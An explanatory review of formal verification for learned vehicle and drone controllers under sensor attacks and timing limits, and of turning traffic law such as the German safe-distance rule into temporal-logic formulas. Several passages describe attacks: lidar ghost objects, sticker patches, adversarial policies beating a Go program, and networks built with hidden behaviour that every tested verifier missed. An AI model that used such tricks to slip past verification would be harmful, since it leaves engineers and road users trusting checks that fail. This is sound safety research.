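# Proving that learned control systems obey safety and legal rules, on time, when their sensors are attacked

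## What has to be proved, and against which attacker

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine and gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, a large fixed calculation whose internal numbers, called weights, are set during training. Learned controllers drive cars, fly drones and manage capacity in mobile networks. To be certain about how such a system behaves, engineers start with a specification, which states precisely what the system must always or never do, in a form that can be checked mathematically. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification in every case the model allows. The proof is harder when an adversary may corrupt what the system senses, and harder still when the system must also react before a deadline.

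When a car follows another on a motorway, its sensors measure the gap, a neural network chooses how hard to brake, and the braking changes the gap that the sensors measure a moment later. This cycle is a closed loop, and a mistake at one step affects the steps that follow. Much of the early work on fooling neural networks dealt with image classifiers, where a slight change to a photograph flips its label but doesn't affect how the next photograph is classified. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that the outputs of a network in a closed loop influence its next inputs, so any looseness in an estimate of what the network might do compounds from step to step. A proof about the network alone therefore establishes little about how the car will behave.

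### The guarantee as one statement

For a controller with fixed weights, the full guarantee is:

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall d \in D,\ \forall a \in A:\quad \xi(x_0,d,a) \models \varphi \quad\text{and}\quad r(x_0,d,a) \le T$$

In words: for every allowed starting state, disturbance and attack, the behaviour meets the specification and every reaction comes before its deadline.

The set $X_0$ contains the starting states, for example every gap above 40 metres at any speed up to 120 km/h. The proof does not cover a lorry that cuts in ten metres ahead, because that state is outside the set. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* and found that many safety claims hold only inside a declared starting region.

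The disturbances $D$ are unintended effects such as gusts, a wet road, and the mismatch between the equations and the real machine. The attacks $A$ are what an adversary may do to the sensors, and the limits on $A$ make up the threat model. Because the statement covers every attack in $A$, the attacker's skill makes no difference. It covers even an attacker who has stolen the weights and computed the worst possible moment to strike, as long as the attack stays within those limits.

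Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, state the safety half in almost this form: at every moment up to a time horizon, for every perception error and every disturbance, the system stays out of a set of failure states. They model the system's estimate of its own state as the true state plus an error of limited size. The error may come from noise, a badly trained vision network or an attacker, and they treat it as hostile in every case. A high enough limit on the error will cover anything that happens on the road, but raising the limit makes the analysis more likely to reject a system that is in fact safe.

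The symbol $\xi$ stands for the resulting behaviour, which is the whole sequence of states, and $\varphi$ for the specification it must satisfy. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use a specification that requires the system to reach a goal from every starting state and to stay outside any unsafe region at every step. Traffic rules often need a richer specification because they depend on the order and timing of events (stop at red, stay until green). Temporal logic is a formal language that can express such rules. However, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, that methods for richer specifications typically scale worse and need stronger assumptions about the environment.

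Finally, $r$ is the longest response time in the run, meaning the delay between an event in the world and the system's action on it, and $T$ is the deadline. Where reactions have different deadlines, each gets its own inequality. Of the guarantee labels that Li and colleagues assigned, 27% were for safety, 2% for timing and 1% for security. The timing and security figures are low partly because the survey left out real-time scheduling and computer security. It could leave them out because researchers treat them as separate fields, but a vehicle under attack needs safety, timing and security guarantees at once.

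A proof in this form applies to a model. Li and colleagues point out that the result carries over to the real machine only if every assumption behind it holds there. An attack on the sensors breaks the assumption that they are accurate, which Li and colleagues suspect is left unstated in many analyses. Only 8.5% of the assumptions they labelled were about sensing and perception.

### What the attacker may do

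Suppose a traffic light sets its timing from detectors that count waiting cars. A bounded perturbation can change every reading, but only by a limited amount, such as two cars per count. In a sparse attack, the attacker controls a limited number of sensors and can make them report anything, so a single detector might report no cars, or five hundred. *MDRC* (2026), a study of traffic-signal control, models both small corruptions that blend into ordinary sensor noise and the complete loss of some readings through damage or jamming, which is a simple case of a sparse attack.

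A physical attack acts on the scene or on the sensor itself, as when someone puts a sticker on a stop sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists stickers and graffiti on signs, along with laser interference with lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Physical attacks are hard to write into $A$. A sticker covers few pixels when the car is far away and many when it is close, and its colours shift with the sunlight, so an accurate description of the attack needs a model of the camera and the street as well as a numerical limit.

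A guarantee against one of these attackers carries over poorly to the others. A proof that the car stays safe when every pixel changes by up to 2% does not cover a sticker that turns fifty pixels from white to black. A defence that tolerates any three compromised sensors out of ten relies on the other seven being correct, so its guarantee does not cover an attacker who perturbs all ten, even by a bounded amount. *Science of Safe AI (2025)*, the report of a workshop that the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised, calls the usual limits on pixel changes narrow and artificial, because real disturbances are rain, fog and alterations to the scene.

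Measurements on image classifiers are consistent with this. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), the network ResNet-50 was 60.85% accurate when attacked with a printed-style patch alone, and 12.49% accurate when random speckle noise was added to the patch. Two transformers, a newer type of network, stayed much more accurate. These figures are test scores for single images, and they don't show that any proof failed. Still, the networks' resistance to patches alone was a poor guide to their resistance to the combination.

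In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. They stress that a false reading does harm only if it survives the later stages, such as the fusion of several sensors, and changes how the vehicle moves. Their example is a ghost car that an attacker injects into lidar data. To trigger hard braking directly, the ghost has to appear very close, and an attacker can hardly place one within five metres against modern lidars. A moving ghost at medium range is easier to inject. If it persists over many frames, the car's prediction software extends its path into a collision course, and the car brakes hard for no reason. Checking only the object detector at close range would miss this attack, which is another reason to state the guarantee for the closed loop.

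### Before deployment, with a probability, or while running

The statement above is a worst-case guarantee, the strongest kind and the hardest to get. Engineers try to prove it before the system goes into service. Akinwande and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the best solvers still do not handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomy applications. For cars that run on one large network from camera to steering, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public papers report better benchmark scores but offer no formal guarantee. Participants in Alur's workshop worried that a system built around exaggerated worst cases may become so cautious that it is less safe.

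Under a probabilistic guarantee, a system obeys a rule with at least a stated probability, rather than in every case. This kind of guarantee suits large networks and messy environments better because it can be based on samples. But it depends on an assumption about how often each situation occurs, which an attacker can make false. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary trips is a small risk until someone learns how to cause it deliberately. After that, a bound calculated for ordinary traffic no longer applies to the traffic the car meets, even though it still holds for ordinary traffic.

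The remaining option is to enforce the rules while the system runs. A safety filter changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep the system safe. A fallback controller, simple enough to verify, takes over when the learned one nears the limit of safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, so that it acts only while the conditions behind the safety argument hold. Nobody then has to verify the large network, but the monitor that decides when to step in needs to know the system's true state. *Science of Safe AI* names the lack of this ground truth as the main limit of run-time monitoring. If the monitor reads sensors that the attacker controls, the attacker may be able to stop it from stepping in.

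### Why testing cannot stand in for a proof

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it recognises every safe system as safe. Sound methods commonly work with the reachable set, which is every state the system could enter from given starting states under any allowed disturbance or attack. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing this set exactly is in general intractable, so the tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the unsafe states may be ones the system can't actually reach.

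To resolve an "unknown" result, a verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one more tightly until it has proved them all or found a counterexample. A counterexample is a specific starting state, disturbance and attack that together lead to a violation. One is enough to refute the guarantee, and engineers can replay it to see what went wrong.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network in a closed loop ever reaches a given set of states, if the loop may run forever. They built a small network that carries out one step of a simple computer on each pass through the loop, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible. The result holds even when the machine under control only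 passes the network's output back as the next state. Any method for the general problem must therefore give up soundness, completeness or guaranteed termination. Practical tools mostly keep soundness, fix a finite time horizon and accept some inconclusive answers.

Passing a test does not prove that a network is safe. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a search for attacks which reports "safe" whenever it finds none is complete, because it passes every safe network, but not sound, because it also passes some unsafe ones. Testing for rare failures also takes a lot of data. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) note in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a company has to drive at least a hundred million miles to be reasonably confident of fewer than one crash per hundred million miles.

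That calculation assumes that trouble arises at random. Uesato and colleagues also built a searcher that used the failures of earlier, weaker versions of a controller to learn which situations were likely to make the finished one fail. In the median case, random testing needed about 110,000 episodes to find a fall by a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, while the searcher needed 33. In simulated driving, the searcher reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure from about 1,000 to 5. A tester who ran 50,000 random episodes on the humanoid would quite likely have seen no fall and approved it.

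High average skill does not protect a system from attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human at the board game Go. The opponent won by luring KataGo into blunders, not by playing well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary.

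A sound proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs on a chip, because computers round and the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 9,007,199,254,740,992 and then subtracting the large number can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that only certain orders or precisions of arithmetic trigger, and every verifier they tested missed it. Their attack requires tampering with the network itself, which goes well beyond corrupting a sensor, but it means the list of assumptions should include the hardware and the numerical software.

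### Late decisions and new weights

A car at 108 km/h travels three metres in a tenth of a second. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests that added delay to driving networks without changing the networks themselves. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the cars completed at least 91% of their routes. At 200 milliseconds, the cars were braking for conditions that had already changed, so they completed only between 0 and 8.35% of their routes, and collision rates reached 83 to 100%.

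An attacker can produce such a delay without touching the computer. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. So the deadline has to hold under the same attacks as the specification. Execution-time analysis covers only part of this, because it bounds how long code takes to run, and the delay here came from a missing object.

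The statement is about fixed weights, so its proof does not carry over to a retrained network, which computes a different function. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites ample evidence that networks lose earlier abilities when they learn new ones, and concludes that without a guarantee in advance, each update calls for a complete re-evaluation. The paper proposes computing a region around the current weights in which every network meets the requirement, and pulling each update back into that region. Its experiments cover image recognition and text tasks, with accuracy on earlier tasks as the requirement. The guarantee is probabilistic because accuracy is checked on a finite sample. For a controller in a closed loop, with an attacker on its sensors, the whole statement would have to be proved for every set of weights in the region, which is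 harder than proving it for one.

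## The safe-distance rule, from legal text to a checkable formula

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), requires a driver behind another vehicle to keep, "as a rule", enough distance to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly brakes. People follow this rule without calculating a distance, but a verifier needs a number because the specification $\varphi$ must be true or false of every sequence of states the car could go through. Whoever writes $\varphi$ has to decide how many metres are enough, how long a car may stay too close after another cuts in, and which exceptions "as a rule" allows. A proof that the controller satisfies $\varphi$ covers only that interpretation of the rule, and a court may read the statute differently.

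*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) splits the translation of legal text into formulas into two steps. Codification expresses the structure of the legal sentence in logic and leaves terms such as "safe distance" as undefined labels. Concretisation defines those labels using positions, speeds and accelerations. The team, which included legal researchers, found concretisation harder.

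### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". $G$ means "always", $F$ "eventually", $X$ "at the next step" and $U$ "until". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, write each rule as a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the car must then do. Legal exceptions go into the premise with a "not" in front of them. In this form the distance rule is short:

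$$G(\text{follows} \Rightarrow \text{safe distance})$$

"Until" is useful for duties that last up to some event. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) uses it for the British stop-sign rule. The car must stay stopped until there is a safe gap in the traffic, and the gap must last until the car enters the junction.

LTL puts events in order, but it has no clock, and the distance rule needs one as soon as another car cuts in. Suppose a car follows at 80 metres and a third car pulls into the middle of the gap. The follower is suddenly too close through no fault of its own, and it can't restore the distance at once. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues dealt with this in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drawing on the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice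 from lawyers. They give the follower a fixed time $t_c$ to recover. Their formula uses metric temporal logic (MTL), which attaches time intervals to the operators:

$$G\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg O_{[0,t_c]}(\text{cut-in} \wedge P(\neg\,\text{cut-in})) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big)$$

$P$ refers to the previous step, so "a cut-in now, and none a step ago" is true only at the moment the cut-in begins. $O_{[0,t_c]}$ is true if a cut-in began within the last $t_c$ seconds, and the "not" in front of it suspends the safe-distance duty for that time. If $t_c$ is 3 seconds and a car cuts in at second 10, the monitor ignores a short gap until second 13 and reports a violation if the gap is still short after that.

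The formula does not constrain the car during those three seconds. A controller could keep the car five metres behind the newcomer, brake only at the end, and still comply, so ensuring a safe recovery requires a separate rule. An attacker could also exploit the exception. If false readings of the lead car's sideways position made it appear to leave the lane and cut in again every three seconds, the duty would stay suspended, and a monitor that read those sensors would never report the short gap.

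Section 4(1) also restricts braking by the vehicle in front, and Maierhofer and colleagues formalise this as a separate rule. A car may brake abruptly only where a hazard ahead or a short gap justifies it. A car that brakes hard for a ghost vehicle in its lidar data, as in the attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, breaks the braking rule while its monitor reports that it is obeying the safe-distance rule.

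Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on measured quantities and can return a number, called the robustness, instead of true or false. For the distance rule, the robustness is the smallest value of "gap minus required distance" during the drive. A result of 12 means the car had 12 metres to spare at the tightest moment, and −4 means it was at worst 4 metres too close. For compound formulas, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger, "always" the smallest over time and "eventually" the largest. The robustness is useful when readings are uncertain, because the car is sure to have kept its distance if the margin is larger than the possible error. A margin of 2 metres, for example, is too small if the error could be 5 metres.

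### How many metres are enough

The Vienna Convention describes a safe distance only by its purpose, which is to let the follower avoid a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop. In 2016, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff turned this into a formula in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a human-written proof. In their model, both cars brake at a constant rate until they stop, and the follower reacts instantly.

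Two of the cases are simple. If the follower would stop short of the place where the front car began to brake, there is no collision. If the follower's stopping point lies at or beyond the front car's stopping point, there must be one. In between, the follower ends up behind the front car, but the two may still have touched on the way. Take a follower at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² and a front car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². The follower needs 56.25 metres to stop and the front car needs 50, so a comparison of stopping points suggests that any gap above 6.25 metres is safe. With a gap of 10 metres, however, the cars collide after about 1.4 seconds, while the follower is still the faster of the two. The correct minimum comes from a different expression,

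$$\frac{(v_o - v_e)^2}{2(a_o - a_e)} = \frac{(20-30)^2}{2(-4+8)} = 12.5 \text{ m},$$

where $v$ is speed, $a$ is the (negative) braking acceleration, $e$ marks the follower and $o$ the other car. Most of the formulas that Rizaldi and colleagues found in the traffic literature assumed that all vehicles brake equally well, so this case never came up in them.

The resulting checker returns "safe" exactly when the model contains no collision, so it is sound and complete. Since Isabelle has checked the algebra, a sceptical reader only has to examine the definitions. Rizaldi and Immler (2026) maintain the proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library, under the same title as the 2016 paper.

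The assumption that the follower reacts instantly most needed correcting. The 2017 paper by Rizaldi and colleagues adds a reaction time during which the follower holds its speed, which raises the number of cases from three to five. A proof in Isabelle again shows that the checker is sound and complete.

### The RSS distance and its response time

A car may speed up rather than hold its speed before it reacts. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) allowed for this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care, under which a car must not cause an accident as long as the others behave within reasonable limits. It does not promise absolute safety, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. The first RSS rule is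 not to hit someone from behind.

The safe distance follows from four steps. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and let $\rho$ be the rear car's response time.

1. During $\rho$ the rear car may do anything, and the worst it can do is accelerate at its maximum rate $a$. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$.
2. It is now travelling at $v_r + a\rho$.
3. It brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$ and needs at most $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$ to stop.
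4. The front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_f$, so it travels at least $v_f^2/2b_f$ before it stops.

The required gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing stopping points is enough here as long as the rear car brakes no harder than the front car, because the collision that Rizaldi and colleagues found, which happens before the cars stop, is possible only when the rear car brakes harder.

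In this example, both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $a = 2$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$ m/s², and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car accelerates to 31 m/s and covers 15.25 metres before it brakes, then needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres. The required gap is therefore 79.1 metres. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the gap.

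| Change | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None (response time 0.5 s) | 79.1 m |
| Response time 1.5 s | 127.1 m |
| Rear car holds its speed while it responds | 71.3 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 19.1 m |
| Front car drives at 27 m/s | 89.8 m |
| Front car's speed unknown | 135.4 m |

Increasing the response time from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds adds 48 metres to the safe distance. The car travels 32 of those metres before it brakes, and it needs the other 16 because it starts braking from a higher speed. If the software normally responds within 0.5 seconds and the car keeps 79.1 metres, a single 1.5-second response can, in the worst case, make it hit the stationary front car at about 70 km/h. The proof of the distance rule therefore depends on an upper bound on the response time, and finding such a bound for real driving software is a separate problem.

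The braking rates matter even more. Raising the rear car's guaranteed braking rate from 4 to 8 m/s² cuts the required gap from 79 metres to 19. Rizaldi and colleagues took their maximum rates from tyre friction on dry roads, which gives 7.84 m/s² for cars and 6.86 for lorries. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define the maximum braking rate clearly and that the rate varies with the road surface. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model of this kind has to make, but it doesn't specify their numerical values. Two manufacturers can therefore follow at very different gaps and both prove that they keep the RSS distance.

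An RSS rule combines a safe distance with a proper response, which the car must begin once the gap is too short. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the car brakes at the maximum comfortable rate after a delay of at most $\rho$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the distance and the response together and proves that cars driving in the same direction stay safe under them. It treats oncoming cars on one lane separately because both drivers share the responsibility for stopping in time. The proper response specifies what the car must do while it is too close, which the cut-in exception did not.

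The *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the same RSS distance to define when a situation is critical, although another measure, such as time to collision, would also fit. Traffic rules mostly use "always", but these formulas rely on "eventually" and "until" because they describe disturbances such as a sudden cut-in. Formulas of this kind could precisely describe the disturbances $D$ that a guarantee covers.

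### When the readings are wrong

So far the car has known the true speeds. Suppose now that the front car drives at 27 m/s, but an attacker makes the rear car's sensor report 30 m/s. Using the false speed, the rear car evaluates every formula correctly, gets a safe distance of 79.1 metres and keeps exactly that distance. It needs 89.8 metres, so it is 10.7 metres too close. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car hits it at about 33 km/h.

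The shortfall is $(\hat v_f^2 - v_f^2)/2b_f$, where $\hat v_f$ is the reported speed. For a fixed error, it grows with speed. The same 3 m/s error produces a shortfall of only 3.2 metres when the front car drives at 7 m/s and the sensor reports 10 m/s. In the motorway example, the false reading has the same effect as an extra 0.23 seconds of response time. A designer could therefore consider sensor error and response time together, and a slower but more accurate perception system might justify a shorter gap than a fast, inaccurate one.

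Against a bounded perturbation, the repair is to compute the distance from the worst values the readings allow. If the gap, the car's own speed and the front car's speed may be wrong by up to $e_d$, $e_r$ and $e_f$, the car must check

$$\hat d - e_d > (\hat v_r + e_r)\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(\hat v_r + e_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{(\hat v_f - e_f)^2}{2b_f},$$

with $\hat v_f - e_f$ replaced by zero if it is negative. With $e_f = 3$ and the other errors at zero, a reported 30 m/s leads to the 89.8 metres that the car really needed. As in the analysis by Lin and colleagues, caution has a price: the car keeps 89.8 metres even when nobody is attacking it.

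If a sparse attack hits the sensor that measures the front car's speed, no limit $e_f$ exists, but the car can still stay safe by leaving room for its own full stopping distance, 135.4 metres in the example, in case the front car stops dead. This is the first of the cases that Rizaldi and colleagues proved safe, and checking it requires only the gap and the car's own speed. If no measurement of the gap can be trusted, the car has no such fallback and can't establish that it obeys the rule.

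A monitor that works with ranges can return "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". Suppose the front car's speed is somewhere between 27 and 33 m/s and the other values are exact. The required distance then lies between 67.3 and 89.8 metres. Whatever the true speed, a gap of 95 metres satisfies the rule and a gap of 60 metres violates it. A gap of 80 metres is undecided. Over a whole drive, the car broke the rule if the monitor returned "violated" at any step, and complied if it returned "satisfied" at every step. Otherwise the drive is undecided. The rule can be satisfied even when its premise is uncertain. If the monitor can't determine whether a vehicle is in the same lane, the rule still holds as long as the gap is large enough.

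A safety filter should treat an undecided result as a violation and increase the gap, but a court deciding whether a car broke the law should not treat it as one.

The 2016 paper by Rizaldi and colleagues includes a checker for ranges of values that is sound but not complete. A "true" result rules out a collision for all values within the ranges, while "false" can mean either that the distance is unsafe or that the checker could not prove it safe. Rizaldi and colleagues ran it on 3,915,006 data points from US Highway 101, recorded by cameras over 640 metres of road for 45 minutes. With exact arithmetic, the distance was safe at 99.74% of the points. On the same data, the range checker could confirm a safe distance at 99.05% of the points with an uncertainty of 1/128 in the inputs, 97.48% with 1/32 and 90.92% with 1/8. A speed uncertainty of 1/8 m/s is far below the 3 m/s in the example above,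 so a monitor that has to allow for a serious attack may often be unable to tell whether the distance is safe in dense traffic.

The predicates in the formula are uncertain too, because a neural network often determines whether the object ahead is a vehicle and which lane it is in. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reviews methods for handling this uncertainty. In one, the network outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Background knowledge is then used to make the sets for related questions agree, which shrinks them by up to 80%. This method suits a three-valued monitor well, but like other probabilistic guarantees, its guarantee may fail once an attacker chooses the inputs. Another method combines the network and the logical rules into one calculation and passes ranges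 of values through it to check whether a small change in the input could alter the conclusion. This addresses bounded perturbations directly, but because it relies on approximation, it too will sometimes return no answer.

### Recorded drivers and simulated software

The 99.74% compliance figure from Highway 101 assumes that drivers react instantly. Esterle and colleagues assumed a reaction time of one second when they checked recordings from motorway merging areas. They found that the German drivers were too close about 8% of the time and the Chinese drivers about 4%. In roughly one lane change in four, the driver also left too little room for the car behind. Esterle and colleagues attribute the difference from the American result to the reaction time, but the roads also differed, and denser traffic near the merges may explain part of it. The share of lawful driving in these studies still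 depends heavily on the assumed reaction time, which the statute doesn't specify.

Recordings also help to debug the formulas. Esterle and colleagues found errors in their definitions this way, and suggest that if nearly every driver appears to break a rule, the rule has probably been formalised incorrectly. Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles. In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the work in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* and tested the formalised rules on over 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. Proving that a car keeps its distance solves only a modest part of the problem. In the German accident figures for 2019 that the 2022 paper cites, too small a distance caused 16.1% of car accidents, mistakes about priority caused 17.6%, and turning, reversing or joining traffic caused another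 18.9%.

The intersection rules require stronger assumptions than the motorway rules. They assume that the car can see the whole junction and that there are no pedestrians, cyclists, buses or police officers giving signals. Proving that a car satisfies these formulas would therefore establish little about how it behaves at an ordinary city crossing.

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) tested driving software against traffic law in *LawBreaker*. They expressed 57 of the 60 Chinese traffic rules they examined in a language based on STL. Their simulator could test only 24, mostly because its maps lacked features such as railway crossings and traffic lights with arrows. None of the 12 motorway rules was among the 24. The team then searched for situations in which Baidu's driving software, Apollo, would break the law. They used robustness to select the situations that came closest to a violation,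 then varied those further.

Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules, and 173 of the generated situations ended in an accident. In one, the car had already reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In another, it had enough room to stop at a yellow light but drove through and caused a crash. Version 6.0, which used deep learning for its decisions, had 96 of the accidents, while the older, hand-programmed version 5.0 had 77. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned version's more aggressive driving.

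Apollo's perception module was still under development, so the team gave the software the true positions of everything around it. These failures therefore happened with perfect sensing and no attacker. Some may come from delays between the simulator and the software, although each one recurred in at least three runs. The guided search had only a modest advantage over random testing, apparently because the software broke the law so often that violations were easy to find. In one junction scenario with version 6.0, the guided search found on average 25 of 82 possible kinds of violation, and random testing found 21.

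### Vague words, exceptions and conflicts

Schwammberger and Alves, citing the AI-and-law scholar Henry Prakken, observed in 2021 that researchers had paid little attention to traffic rules when designing autonomous vehicles. Work since then on formalising these rules has shown that legal language causes difficulties that better logic can't remove.

Vagueness is the most common obstacle to turning a traffic rule into a formula. The rules that Sun and colleagues could not express include two about priority on narrow mountain roads and one that requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff. They could express other rules only after choosing a number themselves. For example, they required a car already at the stop line when the light turns yellow to start moving within two time steps, a figure that does not appear in the law. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that courts need imprecise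 rules because they often lack evidence, and that an autonomous car can be held to precise ones because it records its surroundings. This argument is plausible for a distance in metres, but less so for a duty such as confirming that it is safe to proceed.

Small choices in how a rule is formalised can decide whether a manoeuvre counts as legal. The StVO requires an overtaking driver to return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". In 2017, Rizaldi and colleagues formalised this to mean that the car merges back if and only if the distance is safe. A trajectory from an existing planner failed this test because it didn't merge at the first safe moment. When they weakened the rule to "merges back only if the distance is safe", the same trajectory passed. Esterle and colleagues adopted the weaker reading, which is easier to satisfy but also allows a car to stay in the left lane for the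 rest of its journey.

The distance rule applies "as a rule" ("generally" in another translation), so it allows exceptions. Traffic that is just moving off, for example, can't keep the normal distance. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handle this phrase more carefully, using two formulas that leave some cases undecided. One is true only when the car has certainly complied, and the other only when it has certainly broken the rule. The partial condition for a certain violation requires that neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and that the speed exceeds 10 m/s. Neither formula covers a car that follows too closely at 8 m/s, so a lawyer has to decide.

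This leads to the same three answers as uncertain sensor readings, and one monitor can handle both. But while a better sensor narrows the range of possible speeds, only a court or a legislator can narrow the range of possible meanings.

Rules can also contradict each other. A red light forbids a car to proceed, but in Germany a green arrow sign beside it permits a right turn after stopping. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) proposes modelling each rule as an automaton with clocks and running the automata side by side, so that a verification tool can find such conflicts. Esterle and colleagues found one in the StVO. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let each other in alternately. The second rule isn't written as an exception to the first, so both can apply to a car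 on the main carriageway.

If $\varphi$ joins all the rules with "and", no behaviour satisfies it in such a situation, and the proof fails for every controller. The formula therefore needs priorities. For intersections, Maierhofer and colleagues assign numbers to the signs, and the vehicle with the higher number goes first. A priority road gets 4 or 5 depending on the direction of travel, a junction without signs gets 3, a give-way sign 2, a stop sign 1 and a right turn at the green arrow 0. Manas and colleagues describe a more general approach in their 2025 survey, the rulebook, which ranks rules by importance so that a car may cross a lane marking to avoid a collision.

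Alves and Schwammberger doubt that one global ranking can work, because the right priority depends on the situation. Rankings also make verification harder. To decide whether a car was allowed to break a lower-ranked rule, a monitor must calculate whether the car could have obeyed all the rules by driving differently, which a recording of what it did doesn't show. An attacker can also exploit the ranking by faking an obstacle that makes it appear necessary to break a lower-ranked rule.

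RSS avoids many of these disputes because it starts from a general duty of care rather than a statute, which is why Maierhofer and colleagues object that it has no legal basis. A proof that a car keeps the RSS distance supports the claim that, under stated assumptions, the car won't cause a rear-end collision. Courts and authorities must decide whether keeping that distance also satisfies section 4(1) or the approval law for automated vehicles.

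### Language models as translators

Formalising a traffic code by hand takes experts in both law and logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate the rules. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) tested this in *TR2MTL* on 50 rules, drawn mainly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention. Each model saw two worked examples. A 2023 version of GPT-4 translated 72.91% of the rules correctly when the examples included step-by-step reasoning, and 43.75% when they didn't. The framework also translated three of six rules for ships correctly.

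Models have improved greatly since then, so the kinds of mistake now matter more than the scores. Every formula the best model produced was grammatically valid. The most frequent error was a wrong logical connective, such as "and" for "or", and the second most frequent was a wrong predicate. For example, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", which in logic means "or", since no car is ever at both at once. If a model writes "and", the rule never applies, so every controller provably obeys it, and neither a grammar checker nor a verifier will detect the error.

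The test also left out some of the hardest part, concretisation, because Manas and colleagues had replaced some of the vague phrases before the models saw the rules. The StVO requires drivers to go no faster than they can control the vehicle, and in the data set this became a speed below the maximum limit. On an icy road, a speed below the limit can still be too fast to control the vehicle. The scores therefore measure how well the models codify rules that were already partly concretised.

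Running each formula on example drives whose right answer is known can catch such errors. Manas and colleagues did this on a small scale, with trajectories they built to comply with or violate the rules. They describe their framework as an assistant for a human expert, who edits the model's proposal instead of starting from scratch.

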